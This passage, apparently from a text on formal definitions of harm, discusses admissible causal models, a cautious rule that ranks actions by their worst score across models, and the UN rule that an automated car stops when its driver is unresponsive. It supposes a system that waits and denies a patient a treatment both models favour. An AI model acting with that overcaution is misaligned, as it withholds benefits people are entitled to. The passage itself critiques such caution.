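The parties may also dispute which models are admissible. Suppose each model in the set is a conservative extension of the one before. Under BCH, a single event that does harm in one model also does harm in all the larger ones. "Harm in every model" therefore means harm in the smallest model, and "harm in at least one" means harm in the largest. A defendant needs to get only one very small model admitted to defeat the first claim, and an accuser needs only one large model to establish the second. Reporting the results for several models is still more informative than giving a single verdict, but a judge who must either award or refuse compensation needs a single verdict.

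For a system that has to act, the corresponding safeguard is caution when its models disagree. It could rank actions by their lowest score in any admissible model. Suppose a treatment has a net expected benefit of 3 to a patient, and its expected harm is 0 in one model and 2 in another. With a harm weight $\lambda$ of 2, the treatment scores 3 in the first model and $-1$ in the second. Waiting scores 0 in both, so a cautious system waits, and the patient misses a benefit that both models predict.

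Waiting is sometimes the riskier choice. If the patient would get worse without treatment, so that waiting scores $-2$, the same rule selects treatment. A system that did nothing whenever its models disagreed would wrongly wait. A system that had to take every conceivable model seriously would make the same mistake, because it could nearly always find a model in which its next action does terrible harm.

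Under the UN rule, a car whose driver doesn't respond brings itself to a safe stop. Regulators chose this cautious action in advance, so the car doesn't have to compare models in an emergency. The rule is probably sensible on most roads, but a car that stops on a highway becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it, like the stationary car that Bob's car was trying to avoid.
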